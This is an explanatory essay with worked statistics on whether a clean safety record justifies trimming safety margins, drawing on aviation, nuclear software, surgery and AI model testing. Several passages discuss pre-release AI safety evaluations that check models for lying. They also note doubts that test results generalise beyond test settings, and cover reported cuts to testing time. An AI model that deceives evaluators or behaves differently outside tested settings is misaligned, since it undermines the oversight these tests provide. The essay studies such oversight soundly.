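# When a Safe Record Justifies Smaller Safety Margins

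## What is a safety margin, and what is in dispute when one is trimmed?

A safety margin is anything an organisation holds beyond what normal operation needs, so that an error or a surprise does not become an accident. It may be extra steel in a bridge, a second pump, a week of testing, or a person watching a machine that usually runs well by itself. Margins cost money and take time, and many go unused for years, so organisations often cut them after a long period without an accident. Some engineers and managers regard such cuts as ordinary learning, because they see the original margin as a guess that experience has shown to be too generous. Others answer that a long accident-free record is weak evidence about the rare disasters for which the margin exists.

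The dispute, which recurs in aviation, nuclear power, spaceflight, self-driving cars and AI development, is over whether trimming a margin is recalibration or complacency. The two can look the same when the decision is made. Recalibration is a change of margin, up or down, that follows from evidence about the risk. Complacency is a reduction of margin or watchfulness that the evidence does not support.

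### The forms a margin takes

Engineers often use the term more narrowly. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, distinguishes safety factors, which multiply a requirement, from safety margins, which add to it. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice the greatest load it will bear in practice. The minimum distance that air traffic controllers keep between aircraft is a safety margin. The broader sense includes both, along with tests, inspections and supervision.

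Spare strength is probably the oldest form of safety margin. United States regulations require airliner designers to multiply the largest loads they expect in service by 1.5 and build a structure that survives the result. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen's *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* lists flights that exceeded the expected loads and still landed. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific, rolled over and fell some 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, experiencing forces of up to 5g before the captain regained control.

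A backup part takes over when another part fails. Hansson describes the Swedish plan for nuclear waste, in which a layer of clay surrounds each copper canister. If the copper fails for a reason nobody included in the calculations, the clay may still hold the waste.

The margin in an inspection interval is time. Suppose a crack in a wing takes 9,000 flights to grow from the smallest size an inspector can find to a size that breaks the wing. An airline that inspects every 3,000 flights has three chances to catch the crack, while one that inspects every 8,000 flights may have only one.

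AI developers set aside a test period before releasing a model. As NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains, testers give the model questions or staged scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure what it can do, for instance in hacking or biology, and others check for bad behaviour such as lying. The developer makes fixes, and the testers test the model again.

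When a self-driving car is on trial, the safety margin is a human driver who sits ready to take the wheel. A delay before release is also a margin, because it leaves time for faults to surface before anyone depends on the product. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a law that would require such a delay at AI companies. A developer would have to file a digital fingerprint of each new model version with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before using that version for anything except safety testing, even inside the company. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to ninety, because some problems of more capable models are hard to bring out in a short test.

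People who agree on the size of a safety margin can still disagree about its purpose. On the standard account in structural mechanics, as Hansson reports it, a safety factor compensates for heavier loads than the designer foresaw, weaker materials, imperfect theory, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can often describe the variation in loads and materials with probabilities, but they can hardly do so for mistakes in their own theory, since a calculation cannot easily correct for the chance that it is wrong. Zipay and colleagues take a narrower view of the aircraft factor. They hold that it covers excess loads, the bending those loads cause, and parts slightly thinner than the analysis assumed, and that any protection it gives against a faulty analysis or a misdrilled hole is luck. This disagreement matters when someone proposes a smaller factor, because measuring loads can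 settle much of the question on the narrower view but will not satisfy an engineer who also wants protection from undiscovered mistakes.

### Records, rates and beliefs

A safe record is a stretch of operation in which nobody observed an accident of the kind in question. Its exposure is the amount of operation it covers, measured in flights, hours, miles or runs. The failure rate is the chance of an accident per unit of exposure. Where accidents have happened, dividing their number by the exposure gives an estimate of that rate. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, counts three core-melt accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in the 15,080 reactor-years that the world's commercial reactors had accumulated by the end of 2012. That is about 1 accident per 5,000 reactor-years, whereas the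 first modern, detailed risk assessment of reactors had predicted 1 per 20,000 for American plants. The estimate also depends on the period chosen, since two of the three accidents fell within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of 1 per 2,000.

Dividing accidents by flights doesn't give a useful estimate of the failure rate when there have been no accidents, because the result is zero whether the record covers ten flights or ten million. An assessor can instead start with a prior, the probabilities assigned to each possible failure rate before looking at the record, and then use the record to update it to a posterior.

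Suppose a dealer sells two kinds of second-hand pump that look identical. Sound pumps break down on 1 day in 100 and worn pumps on 1 day in 10. Half the stock is worn, so a buyer starts with a 50 per cent chance of having a worn pump. Over ten days, about 90 of every 100 sound pumps would run without a breakdown, and about 35 of every 100 worn ones. Of those 125 pumps, 35 are worn, so after ten days without a breakdown the buyer should put the probability of having a worn pump at 28 per cent. The buyer's estimate of the chance of a breakdown on the eleventh day falls from 5.5 per cent to about 3.5 per cent.

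Suppose that half the sound pumps and half the worn ones also have a hidden flaw that bursts the casing on 1 day in 10,000 and floods the building. The buyer learned a good deal about the risk of a breakdown from the ten clean days, but almost nothing about the risk of a flood, because ten days without a flood are almost equally likely with the flaw and without it. The buyer's estimate of the chance that the pump has the flaw therefore stays within a tenth of a percentage point of 50 per cent. If a breakdown costs $100 and a flood $1 million, the expected loss on the eleventh day is about $3.50 from breakdowns and $50 from floods. The flood is a tail failure, meaning one so rare that the record may contain none and so costly that it dominates the expected loss.

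### Forty clean releases

Imagine an AI developer that has released 40 models, none of which has led to a serious incident. It tested each model for six weeks before release, and now proposes to test new models for only two weeks.

Its exposure is 40 releases. Counting conversations with users would give a far larger number, but a fault that training builds into a model is present in every conversation with that model, so releases are the better unit for such faults. The cut would save four weeks of testing per model, or 160 weeks over the next 40 releases. The company itself decides whether to make the cut. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that much AI safety testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models. The organisation that pays for the margin therefore often judges how much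 of it is necessary.

**The case for two weeks** starts with how the original six weeks were chosen. Nobody had released such models before, and somebody picked a number that felt safe. Margins often begin this way. Genic and colleagues, writing about industrial plant, cite the saying that the factor of safety is a factor of ignorance, and they observe that engineers often keep oversizing equipment even when they have long experience with the same kind. Better knowledge can justify a smaller margin. In the early 1920s, when designers could not predict wing loads accurately, the factor for American aircraft was nominally 2.0. The Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930. According to Zipay and colleagues, the value evolved as engineers gathered flight data and saw that aircraft with an implied factor of 1.5 were flying safely. Formal rules leave room for such revisions. NASA's *Structural Design and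 Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* sets minimum factors but allows lower ones if an adequate engineering risk assessment justifies them.

The record is also evidence, and an assessor would be wrong to ignore it. If the true rate of serious incidents were 1 in 10 releases, the company would have had only about a 1.5 per cent chance of getting through 40 releases without one. Technologies also tend to become safer with use. Benjamin and colleagues found that, across 19 families of space launcher, 28 per cent of the first five launches failed, compared with about 7 per cent of all launches up to 1999. In the programmes they studied closely, the chance of losing a vehicle halved after about 40 flights. This is less reassuring for the developer than it seems, because the launch engineers improved their vehicles by removing the cause of each failure after it occurred, and a company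 with 40 clean releases has had no serious incidents to learn from.

A margin against one danger can also leave fewer resources for guarding against others. Hansson's encyclopedia article *Safety Factors* gives the example of a tree with a thick stem, which withstands storms better but may lose the competition for light to taller, thinner neighbours. Similarly, four weeks of a skilled tester's time could go into watching the models already in use or repairing known faults. An organisation that never trims its margins will end up devoting much of its effort to the dangers it worried about first.

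Opponents of trimming the margin accept that the record rules out a high rate of incidents, but their concern has always been a rare catastrophe. If one release in 1,000 led to a catastrophe, a developer would still have a 96 per cent chance of getting through 40 releases without one. The developer should therefore expect a clean record whether or not that danger exists.

The other objection is that the margin itself may have produced the safe record. Suppose that in weeks three to six the testers found a dangerous fault in three of the 40 models, and the developer repaired each one before release. There were no serious incidents, but with a two-week test there might have been three. Each find was a demand on the margin, meaning that there would have been an accident without it. A count of incidents leaves these demands out. Aviation has the same problem. In 1979 a TWA Boeing 727 fell about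 34,000 feet in 63 seconds and landed with heavy structural damage and no deaths. Zipay and colleagues include it among the airliners that survived conditions beyond their limits, but it would not appear in a table of fatal crashes.

Hansson adds an argument that does not depend on records. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing design for an unsinkable ship and an analysis showing that lifeboats would cost more than $1,000 million for each life saved, money that could save more people elsewhere. He argues that a good engineer would fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. His precedent is the Titanic, which carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board because its watertight compartments supposedly made it unsinkable. Taken alone, this argument would justify any margin at any price, because any calculation may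 be wrong, but Hansson concedes in his encyclopedia article that designers must always balance reserve capacity against its cost. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, likewise treat the two methods as complementary, with probabilistic analysis for setting priorities and safety factors for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

Critics also worry that the first cut will lead to more. If 40 clean releases justify cutting testing to two weeks, 40 more may seem to justify cutting it to one. In *Challenger*, a study of the space shuttle's loss, Starbuck and Milliken (1988) call this process fine-tuning, meaning repeated small adjustments to a working system to lower costs or raise output. They argue that fine-tuning makes success less likely and continues until a serious failure occurs.

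### Three reasons for a cut

Arguments about trimming often go wrong because people defend one cut with several different reasons at once, and each reason needs its own evidence.

The company may believe that the risk is lower than it used to think. A clean record bears directly on this, as does a better understanding of how models fail, though the pumps show the limits of a clean record. The aircraft designers of the 1930s had both a record and measurements of the loads.

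The company may instead believe that the margin is useless because the last four weeks of testing would not stop an accident even if the danger were as great as ever. The number of clean releases is nearly irrelevant to this claim. To judge it, the company would need to check the testers' log for what they found in weeks three to six and consider whether they would have found it in the first two. There is some reason to doubt the tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are very informative outside the settings in which the testers obtained them. But a company that shortens its tests because of this doubt must also give up much of its confidence in the models that passed them, and it has at least as much reason to look for a better test as to shorten the current one.

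People may also want to trim a margin because of competition or tight budgets. These pressures are a reason to want a cut, but they aren't evidence about the danger. Managers may still decide openly to accept more risk in return for speed. But the pressure can itself make accidents more likely. Benjamin and colleagues cite a method for predicting human error in which a continual shortage of time raises the chance of error fivefold.

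In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety tests. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, says that testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for a newer model, o3. The newspaper's sources attributed the change to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed to the efficiency of automated testing, which amounts to a claim that months of testing were no longer necessary. One tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, thought that the moment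 called for more caution. In The Decoder's account, nobody defends the cut by saying that the models had become less dangerous or by citing a clean record. Somebody could check OpenAI's claim about automation by running the long programme again on a new model and counting the faults that the short one had missed.

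## How much does a run of successes lower the estimated risk?

A clean record can justify a smaller margin if it lowers the estimated risk, and almost any run of successes should lower it a little. An engineer who would raise her estimate after an accident has to lower it after a trial without one. Her estimate before the trial is the average of the estimates she would hold after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, so if an accident would raise it, a success must lower it. If an organisation raises its estimates after accidents but never lowers them after years without one, its margins will only grow.

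How far a run of successes should lower the estimated risk depends on how much exposure the record covers and on what the assessor believed beforehand. When the record is short, the earlier belief often matters more.

### The highest failure rate that fits the record

Suppose that every trial has the same chance p of failure and that no trial affects another. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. This chance shrinks as p grows, and by convention statisticians stop at the value of p that brings it down to 5 per cent:

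(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the zero-failure bound on p at 95 per cent confidence is about 3/n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the rule for doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Winkler, Smith and Fryback returned to its example of a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients to make their images clearer, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002). The standard agent causes a serious reaction in 15 patients out of 10,000. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The rule puts the upper bound on the new agent's risk at 3/167, or 1.8 per cent. That is twelve times the known risk of the old agent, so the clean record is far too short to show that the new agent is even as safe as the old one. In *Probability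 of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues advised surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero or have not yet had a disaster themselves.

The Space Shuttle flew 24 times without losing a vehicle before the Challenger disaster of January 1986. For those flights, the shortcut 3/n gives an upper bound of 12.5 per cent on the risk of loss per flight, and the exact equation gives 11.7 per cent. Browne, in a published comment on the paper by Winkler and colleagues, suggests 3/(n + 1.7), which is almost exact even for short records. For the AI developer with 40 clean releases, the bound is 7.2 per cent per release.

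The Shuttle's 12 per cent bound means that if the chance of disaster on each flight had been any higher, a run of 24 clean flights would have come up less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the true chance was 12 per cent, or even that it was probably close to that. A chance of 1 in 10,000 fits the same record much better. Drug regulators' guidance favours using the rule to assign a frequency to a side effect that nobody saw in the trials, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make some side effects look more common than they are. The result is even more pessimistic when an analyst multiplies several bounds together, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out.

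An upper bound chosen for caution can even make a danger look smaller when it is used as an estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the bound as the rate of false alarms gave a chance of less than 2 per cent that she had the disorder. Winkler and colleagues thought 1 in 14,000 was a better estimate of that rate, which raised the chance to about 5 per cent.

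### The chance of failure next time

Deciding on a margin usually requires an estimate of the risk as well as a ceiling on it. The oldest method is Laplace's rule of succession. Its prior treats every failure probability p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n successes, each value has a weight proportional to (1 − p)^n, and the weighted average of p is 1/(n + 2). This gives 1/26, or about 4 per cent, for the Shuttle after 24 flights, and 1/42, or 2.4 per cent, for the developer.

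Laplace's rule puts the chance of failure at one in two before the first trial. This is an odd starting point because nobody would put a crew on a spacecraft at those odds.

A more realistic prior reflects both how large the risk seemed and how much evidence that estimate was worth. The Gamma-Poisson update assumes that failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, and it describes the belief about that rate with a Gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. The first works like a count of failures already seen, and the second like the exposure in which they occurred, so the prior mean is a/b. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that after an exposure t without failures the mean becomes a/(b + t). Each failure would add 1 to the numerator.

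If an assessor's prior mean is 1 failure in 100 trials and her opinion is worth 100 trials, then a is 1 and b is 100. Her estimate falls to 1 in 200 after 100 clean trials and to 1 in 1,000 after 900. The first clean trial lowers the estimate by only about 1 per cent, whereas a failure on that trial would have nearly doubled it. Each halving also takes longer than the last, with the first requiring 100 clean trials, the second another 200 and the third another 400.

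| Clean record | Zero-failure bound (95%) | Rule of succession | Prior of 1 in 100, worth 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Shuttle flights | 11.7% | 3.8% | 0.81% |
| 40 releases | 7.2% | 2.4% | 0.71% |
| 900 trials | 0.33% | 0.11% | 0.10% |

The two estimates started at 1 in 2 and 1 in 100. They are still far apart after 24 or 40 trials, but they nearly agree after 900.

### From a lower estimate to a smaller margin

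Let m be the amount of margin and c the cost of each unit. Let L be the loss from an accident and p the chance that the danger arises. Suppose that each unit of margin cuts the expected loss to about 37 per cent of what it was, so that m units leave an expected loss of L p e^(−m). The total cost is

cm + L p e^(−m)

Adding a little more margin costs c per unit and reduces the expected loss by L p e^(−m) per unit. It is worth adding margin until the two are equal, at m = ln(Lp/c). If Lp is less than c, the best margin is zero. A record that halves p therefore lowers the best margin by only ln 2, or about 0.69 units, however large L is.

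Suppose that two weeks of the developer's testing is one unit, and that six weeks, or three units, was right for the company's first estimate of the risk. Cutting the test to two weeks removes two units, which is justified only if p has fallen by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If an assessor's initial estimate was 1 in 100 and carried the weight of 100 releases, 40 clean releases lower p to 1 in 140. That justifies a cut of ln 1.4, or 0.34 units, which is about five days. Justifying the full four-week cut would take about 640 clean releases.

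A defender of the cut can reasonably reply that the six weeks were only a guess, so the original belief was never worth 100 releases. If it was worth only six, 40 clean releases lower the estimate by a factor of more than seven, and the formula supports the whole cut. But a belief worth so few releases also changes sharply after an incident. One serious incident on the next release would raise the estimate about seventeenfold, and a company that defends its cut this way is committed by the same formula to adding nearly six weeks of testing.

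Laplace's rule would justify an even larger reduction. Forty clean releases lower its estimate from 1/2 to 1/42, a factor of 21. Since ln 21 is just over three units, the developer could drop the test entirely. The estimate falls this far only because it starts at 1/2, which means expecting half of all releases to cause a serious incident.

Because the expected loss is proportional to p, the formula should use the posterior mean of p. Winkler and colleagues make the same point about decisions in general, and recommend reporting the full range of belief honestly rather than entering a deliberately cautious number. The calculation still favors caution because cutting two units too many costs nearly four times as much as keeping two too many, since the expected loss grows faster and faster as the margin shrinks.

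The derivation assumes that every unit of margin removes the same proportion of the danger and that the loss can be measured in money. It also assumes that p, the chance that the danger arises before the margin has any effect, will be the same in the future as in the past. The most important assumption is that the record is direct evidence about p. If the record is clean mainly because the margin works, p may not have fallen at all, and the formula does not justify cutting the margin.

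Even if all the assumptions hold, the justified cut in the safety margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of clean trials. Each further cut of 0.69 units requires p to halve again, and each halving takes twice as many additional clean trials as the one before. A manager who shortens the test by a week after every ten clean releases will soon have cut more than the evidence supports, even if the first cut was sound.

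### A billion hours without a failure

For some systems the required failure rate is so low that no practicable record can show that they meet it. Civil aviation requires less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

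They ask how much failure-free running it would take to believe that a piece of software meets the target. If the failure rate is constant at λ per hour, the chance of getting through t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). An assessor who starts close to ignorance gives every rate the same weight. After t₀ clean hours, averaging over the rates that remain plausible gives a chance of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

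that the software will run for another t hours without failing. When t equals t₀ this is one half. A clean period therefore gives even odds of an equal clean period to come, and even odds of a billion clean hours require a billion clean hours already observed. One machine would need about 114,000 years to accumulate them, and a thousand machines running day and night would need 114 years. The zero-failure bound is stricter still and asks for three billion hours.

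The same reasoning gives the AI developer roughly even odds of getting through its next 40 releases without a serious incident if it keeps the six-week test.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that a prior of near ignorance is rather unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about how well a team has built its software. They therefore ask what an assessor would have to believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a program has a 50 per cent chance of running for a million hours. In one of their examples, she must already put that chance at 46 per cent. The test raises her estimate by only four percentage points, so nearly all her confidence comes from what she believed beforehand.

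Such a belief needs its own evidence, which could come from experience with earlier products. Littlewood and Wright (1996), in *Reliability Prediction of a Software Product Using Testing Data from other Products*, calculated how much this experience helps. They assumed that an assessor has no reason to expect one product in a family to be more reliable than another, but knows that their true failure rates differ. In their examples, even excellent records from earlier products raised confidence in the next one only modestly, because learning how much products vary takes data on many products and a company usually has a lot of data on only a few.

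*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes an example from the early 1990s at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The safety case required the software that shuts down the reactor to fail on no more than 1 call in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system, built without software, could support a stronger claim than anyone had made for it. Later testing of the software supported 1 in 1,000 with high confidence. By the same arithmetic as the zero-failure bound, 99 per cent confidence takes about 4,600 calls without a failure.

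### How much depends on the prior

Two reasonable-looking analyses of the same record can give very different estimates, as they do for the contrast agent. Winkler and colleagues begin with a belief centred on the old agent's risk of 0.15 per cent, with a 95 per cent chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75 per cent. After the 167 patients without incident, their estimate is 0.022 per cent, nearly seven times lower than the old agent's risk. Laplace's rule gives 0.59 per cent, about four times the old agent's risk.

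Their prior is the more sensible of the two, since nobody expects a new agent to harm half the patients who receive it. But the record is weak evidence for a sevenfold drop in the estimated risk. Even if the new agent were as risky as the old, there would be a 78 per cent chance that none of the 167 patients had a reaction. The estimate fell so far because the prior carried only as much weight as data from 28 patients. Choosing a neutral prior doesn't solve the problem, because statisticians use several, and for these 167 patients they give upper limits on the risk ranging from almost zero to 1.8 per cent.

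Hospital data provide a check on how well clean records predict later results. *The Zero Mortality Paradox in Surgery*, by Dimick and Welch, looked at American hospitals where no patient had died of a given operation for three years. According to the medical blog Respectful Insolence (*surgery past performance is no guarantee*, 2008), their death rates in the following year were no different from those of other hospitals, and were higher for operations on the pancreas. A hospital could easily have a clean record by chance. If it performs ten operations a year, each with a 3 per cent risk of death, it has a 40 per cent chance of going three years without a death. When hospitals are much alike and each performs few operations, an assessor should start from the average for all hospitals and adjust it very little for a clean record.

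### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor can often defend one or two beliefs about a system but not a full probability distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, she states only the beliefs she can defend. The method then updates every prior consistent with those beliefs using the system's record, and gives the least favourable result.

Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99 per cent sure that a protection system fails on no more than 1 call in 2,000, and who states no other belief about its failure rate. The least favourable prior consistent with this assigns 99 per cent probability to a failure rate of exactly 1 in 2,000 and 1 per cent to a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the first call is then 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1 in 95.

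A single success shows that the system does not always fail, so the least favourable prior changes. The remaining 1 per cent of the expert's belief now raises the estimate most when placed at a failure rate low enough to be plausible given the record but high enough to matter. After 50 clean calls, that rate is about 1 in 50, and the estimated chance of failure on the next call is about 1 in 1,750. Further successes can never bring the estimate below 1 in 2,000, because the expert did not say how much of her 99 per cent lay below that figure. The estimate can go lower if she also thinks that the system may have no faults at all, and if she gives that even odds, it falls to about 1 in 5,300 after 1,000 clean calls.

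Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, gave a general solution for the probability that software will handle a series of future calls without failing. In one comparison, the goal is a 99 per cent chance that it will handle the next 46 calls correctly. An assessor who treats every failure rate as equally likely reaches that goal after 4,602 calls without a failure. A second assessor assumes only the probabilities that this flat prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. She needs 46,861 calls without a failure. The two assessors agree on those three probabilities, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from the first assessor's assumption that all failure rates within each range are equally likely. Both figures assume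 that calls are independent, which is often untrue of real software.

The method needs care when it is used to decide how much margin to remove. In the protection system example, the reported chance of failure fell from 1 in 95 to 1 in 1,750 over 50 calls. Under the margin formula, that eighteenfold fall would justify removing almost three units. But the fall is so large only because the starting figure was so pessimistic, and Bishop and colleagues warn that a prior which is cautious about one quantity need not be cautious about another. For a cut in margin, the cautious prior is the one under which the estimate falls least. The expert's single belief is compatible with a prior that puts the failure rate almost certainly very close to 1 in 2,000, and under that prior 50 calls without a failure change almost nothing. To justify a cut, she would also have to defend a belief about how widely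 the possible failure rates are spread, using evidence from outside the record, such as the failure rates of comparable systems.

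## Why can a long safe record say little about rare catastrophes?

Suppose an assessor thinks that a machine either has no fault or has one that makes it fail on 1 trial in 100, and considers the two equally likely. The machine then runs 300 trials without failing. A faulty machine would do that only about 5 per cent of the time, so the probability of a fault drops from 50 per cent to just under 5. If the suspected fault instead caused a failure on only 1 trial in 10,000, a faulty machine would get through 300 trials 97 per cent of the time, almost as often as a sound one. The same record would then lower the probability of a fault only from 50 per cent to 49.

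If the frequent fault were present, the assessor should have expected 3 failures, so seeing none is strong evidence against it. If the rare fault were present, she should have expected only 0.03 failures, so she would expect to see none either way. It takes 30,000 clean trials to bring the probability of the rare fault down to 5 per cent.

When both faults are possible, a clean record can make the rare fault more probable. Suppose the assessor assigns a probability of one third each to no fault, the frequent fault and the rare fault, and the machine can have at most one fault. After 300 clean trials, the probability of the frequent fault falls to 2 per cent. The other two possibilities become more probable as a result, with the rare fault rising from 33 to 48 per cent. Yet the chance of any failure on the next trial falls more than elevenfold, so the formula for the best margin, ln(Lp/c),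 appears to support removing nearly two and a half units.

That is reasonable for a margin that guards against the frequent failure. But if the rare failure causes 10,000 times the loss, it accounts for almost all the expected loss, which has risen by about 40 per cent per trial. This rise depends on the assumption that the machine can have only one fault. If the faults occur independently, the probability of the rare one barely changes. Either way, an organisation has to identify which danger a margin guards against before applying the record to it.

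### Losses with a heavy tail

An organisation that has had many small accidents can average their costs, but the average can mislead it in much the same way as a clean record. Losses have a heavy tail when very large ones are rare but still make up much of the total. The standard example is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest loss is $1,000 and the chance that a loss exceeds x thousand dollars is x^(−1.1), the true mean is $11,000. Half of that mean comes from losses above $1 million, but only about 1 loss in 2,000 is that large. A company that has recorded 100 losses therefore has a 95 per cent chance of never having seen one.

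The average of 100 such losses is typically about $5,000, less than half the true mean. Even with 10,000 losses, it is typically only about $7,000. At either size, about nine in ten companies would underestimate the mean. The rest would overestimate it, sometimes enormously, because their losses include a disaster. If the losses followed an exponential distribution with the same mean, the average of 100 would usually be between $9,000 and $13,000, and companies would overestimate about as often as they underestimated.

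The exponent of 1.1 is a severe case. With an exponent of 3, the mean is $1,500, and 100 losses usually average within $200 of it. If a company knew that large losses followed the same law as small ones, it could easily use 100 losses to tell the two exponents apart. But it usually has no large losses with which to check that assumption.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

When data are limited, an assessor's probability distribution can have a fat tail even if the process she is studying has a thin one. Weitzman (2009) built an argument about global warming on this point in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. The first half of his argument applies to any danger whose scale people have to estimate from experience.

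Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with a known average and a spread that the assessor has to estimate. Ten observations suggest a spread of 1. If that were exactly right, the chance of an outcome five units below the average would be 1 in 3.5 million. But the true spread might be 1.5 or 2, and a wider spread makes extreme outcomes so much more likely that these possibilities account for most of the estimated chance. Including them, starting from a standard neutral prior, raises the chance to about 1 in 3,700. With 100 observations that suggest the same spread, it is about 1 in 800,000, still about four times the bell-curve figure. The assessor's uncertainty about the spread turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, whose tail shrinks only as a power of the distance from the average, so the ratio between the two estimates grows without limit for more extreme outcomes.

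The second half of the argument concerns the size of the loss. Weitzman lets the uncertain quantity be the logarithm of future consumption, and assumes that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people the poorer they are. As the outcome worsens, that worth grows exponentially while the probability shrinks only as a power, so the product of the two eventually grows without limit. The expected value of one more sure unit of future consumption is therefore infinite after any finite number of observations. To make this precise, Weitzman sets a floor below which consumption cannot fall and shows that the expected value grows without limit as the floor approaches zero, a result he calls the dismal theorem. If it held for a safety margin, the expected loss Lp would be infinite, and no clean record could justify reducing the margin.

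Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem's conditions fail in a wide range of cases. His later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), explains that even with a fat tail, the expected loss is infinite only if harm grows fast enough to outweigh the falling probabilities. In a simplified version of the model, some fat tails give a finite answer. The theorem also treats near-zero consumption as infinitely bad. No society behaves as if it believed this, since it would then spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000.

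His objection about policy matters most for margins. The theorem doesn't include policies, and a disaster that no one could prevent may dominate the expected loss without affecting the best decision. Nordhaus offers a more practical test, using a building code for an earthquake zone. A planner who ignores earthquakes rarer than one in 100 years might keep buildings 100 metres from the fault line. She then repeats the calculation with the one-in-1,000-year earthquake, the one-in-10,000-year earthquake and so on. She can stop if the distance soon settles. But if it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the rarest earthquakes determine the decision and there is no best distance.

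Nordhaus found no case in which the tail clearly had that much influence. The historical falls in consumption he examined did not have fat enough tails. *Testing the dismal theorem* estimated the fatness of the tail in three widely used models of the climate and the economy, with more mixed results. Two did not support the theorem, but the third did at low discount rates, which give more weight to the distant future.

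The theorem is a poor argument against reducing most industrial safety margins, because the loss from a burst pump or a fallen bridge is limited. But the tail fattens even when losses are limited. In the bell-curve example, an assessor who trusted the estimate from ten observations would have underestimated the chance of the extreme outcome by a factor of nearly a thousand.

### When many trials amount to a few

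All these calculations treat each trial as an independent chance to fail, but real trials often share conditions. A test team may choose all its cases from the same easy region, or test flights may all take place in summer, so that none encounter winter weather.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe dependence between trials with one extra number, the chance that a trial fails if the previous one failed. If trials are independent, this equals the ordinary failure rate. At the other extreme it equals 1, and the system fails either on every trial in a series or on none. Such a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing one trial and the same chance of passing a million, so the trials after the first add no evidence.

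Even a small suspicion of this kind can weaken the evidence from a long safe record. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a system is good and fails independently on 1 trial in 100,000, and a 45 per cent chance that it is bad and fails independently on 1 in 1,000. She gives the remaining 5 per cent to the possibility that it is equally bad but its failures all come together. After 10,000 clean trials, her confidence that the system is good rises to 90 per cent, because a bad system with independent failures would almost certainly have failed by then. After 100,000 it falls to 79 per cent, and after a million it is below a tenth of 1 per cent. Even a good system should have failed about ten times in a million trials, so the most likely explanation for a perfect record is that the trials were not independent.

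Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference to prove a general result of this kind for the least favourable case. In their example, three assessors begin 60, 63 and 83 per cent confident that a system meets the Sizewell B target of 1 failure in 10,000 calls. Each also allows a 5 per cent chance that successes and failures cluster (positive correlation) and a 5 per cent chance that they tend to alternate. If the assessors ignored these doubts, their confidence would climb towards certainty as clean tests accumulated. With the doubts included, it climbs almost as fast at first, then peaks and falls towards zero. The suspicion of clustering causes all of the fall, while that of alternation has no visible effect.

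Even a very small suspicion that the tests were correlated can greatly weaken what an assessor can claim. A follow-up paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), considers a system that has passed 100,000 tests. An assessor who is sure that the tests were independent can be 99 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.000047, or about 1 in 21,000. If she gives positive correlation a probability of just 0.35 per cent, the bound rises to 0.1, or 1 in 10. A claim at 99 per cent confidence allows only 1 per cent of doubt, and after so many passed tests her small initial doubt has grown beyond that.

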